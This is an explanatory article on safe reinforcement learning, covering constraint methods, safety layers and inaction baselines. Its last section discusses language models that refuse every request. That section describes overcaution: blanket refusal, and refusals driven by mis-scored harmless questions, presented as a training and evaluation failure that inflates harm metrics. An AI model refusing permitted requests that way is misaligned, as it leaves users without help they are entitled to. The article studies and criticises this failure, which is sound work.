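In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) states a constrained version of the problem, in which the agent must maximise its expected total reward while keeping every safety signal, such as a temperature, below its limit at every step. Many methods for this problem use Lagrange multipliers.

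Doing nothing solves this problem only when no safe policy gets more reward, but training may still end with that policy if an agent incurs many penalties before it finds its first reward. In one of Dalal and colleagues' tasks, a spaceship gets 1,000 points for reaching a target, and in one version it loses 1,000 for coming too close to a wall. Suppose an untrained agent reaches the target in 10% of its attempts and incurs one penalty in each of the others. It then averages −800 points per attempt, while a ship that stays still, away from the walls, gets zero. With one penalty per failure, the agent has to reach the target in more than half of its attempts to average more than zero.

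In practice, the penalised spaceships stayed active and kept hitting the walls. Their total rewards were strongly negative, so they did worse than a motionless ship would have done in open space.

Dalal and colleagues instead use a safety layer that changes an action as little as possible while keeping the predicted safety signal within its limit. Suppose a ball is at position 0.88, the limit is 0.9, and each unit of velocity moves the ball 0.1 before the next decision. If the agent chooses a velocity of 1, the predicted position is 0.98, so the layer reduces the velocity to 0.2.

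The layer prevents collisions without penalizing the agent, so attempting the task does not reduce its reward. In four tasks with ten training runs each, agents with the layer never violated a constraint, and in the spaceship tasks only they learned to reach the target. These experiments do not prove that agents with the layer will never violate a constraint, because the layer relies on a learned approximation of how actions change the safety signals.

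The reward of an inactive agent is a useful baseline, like the accuracy of a constant classifier. In Dalal and colleagues' ball task, the reward at each step is 1 − 10 × (distance to the target)², or zero if that is negative. If the targets are spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.8, an agent that leaves the ball in the middle averages 0.70 per step in one dimension and about 0.25 in three. An average of 0.7 in the one-dimensional task would not be evidence that the agent had learned to follow the target.

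A reward can also penalize inaction. Wang and colleagues trained a robot to cross a small area with an obstacle. It lost 0.01 times its distance from the goal at every step, lost 5 for a collision and gained 10 for arriving. A robot parked 3 units from the goal would lose as much in 167 steps as in a collision. When Wang and colleagues used their barrier function to correct unsafe actions, the collisions stopped, but the final reward was lower than without the correction. They attribute the lower reward to a certified set that was smaller than necessary, which restricted exploration. Neither this experiment nor Dalal and colleagues' shows an agent that stayed safe by barely acting.

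### Language models that refuse every request

For a language model, refusing every request is the equivalent of a constant output. If harmlessness is the only requirement, blanket refusal satisfies it.

A constrained formulation adds an objective:

maximise average helpfulness, subject to average harm ≤ c.

The helpfulness and harm scores are averaged over a distribution of requests and the model's possible answers, and these scores often come from other trained models. Blanket refusal stays within the harm limit but has almost no helpfulness, so any useful model within the limit is a better solution. Training can still produce too many refusals if the harm scores are wrong. For example, if the scoring model gives a high harm score to a question about how to kill a frozen computer program, refusing that question lowers the measured harm.

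The guarantees are statistical at best. If a model gives no harmful answer to 3,000 randomly chosen requests, its true rate of harmful answers is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. This bound holds only for requests from the same source, and an attacker will choose different ones. Testing every possible request is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) allows about 10⁴⁷ requests of just ten tokens. A proof would also need a formal definition of a harmful answer.

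The wrongful-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. A model that refuses every request never gives a harmful answer, but its wrongful-refusal rate is 100%, so the harmful-answer rate means little on its own. Combining the two rates into one score can also mislead, because a model that refuses everything scores well when most of the test requests are harmful.
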